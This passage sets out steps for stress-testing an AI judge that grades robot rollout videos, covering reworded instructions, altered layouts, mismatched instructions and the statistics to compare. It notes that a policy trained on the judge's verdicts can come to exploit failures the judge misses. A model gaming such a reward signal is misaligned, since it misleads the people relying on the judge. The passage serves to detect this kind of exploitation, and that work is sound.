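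4. **Change the presentation.** Show each rollout in its original form, with a reworded instruction and with a different image layout, and ask for two verdicts on each version. This gives 1,200 verdicts per judge. With RoboJev, the computing time would cost about 23 cents by Chen's estimate, so labelling and building the pairs would take up most of the budget.

5. **Change the instruction's meaning.** Give some successful videos an instruction that the robot did not fulfil, such as the name of a different peg. A judge that was stable in the previous step should now change its verdict.

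The results to compare are acceptance, rejection, $J$, reverse errors, unreadable answers and the share of pairs in which the judge is right about every version. With 100 pairs and a $J$ of around 0.4, the margin of error is about ±0.11. Testing a repair with an expected improvement of 0.05, such as cropping on FailBench, would require several times as many pairs.

If acceptance and rejection move in opposite directions and $J$ stays about the same, the repair has probably only shifted the cut-off, which the team can do without the repair. If $J$ rises on ordinary attempts but not on the matched pairs, the new judge may be using a surface cue more effectively, which would make the judge risky to use as a training reward.

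The team should repeat the test when it changes the robot or the cameras, and after any training that uses the judge's verdicts as a reward. Failures that the judge misses can become more common after such training, so the next test set needs to include the new policy's failures.
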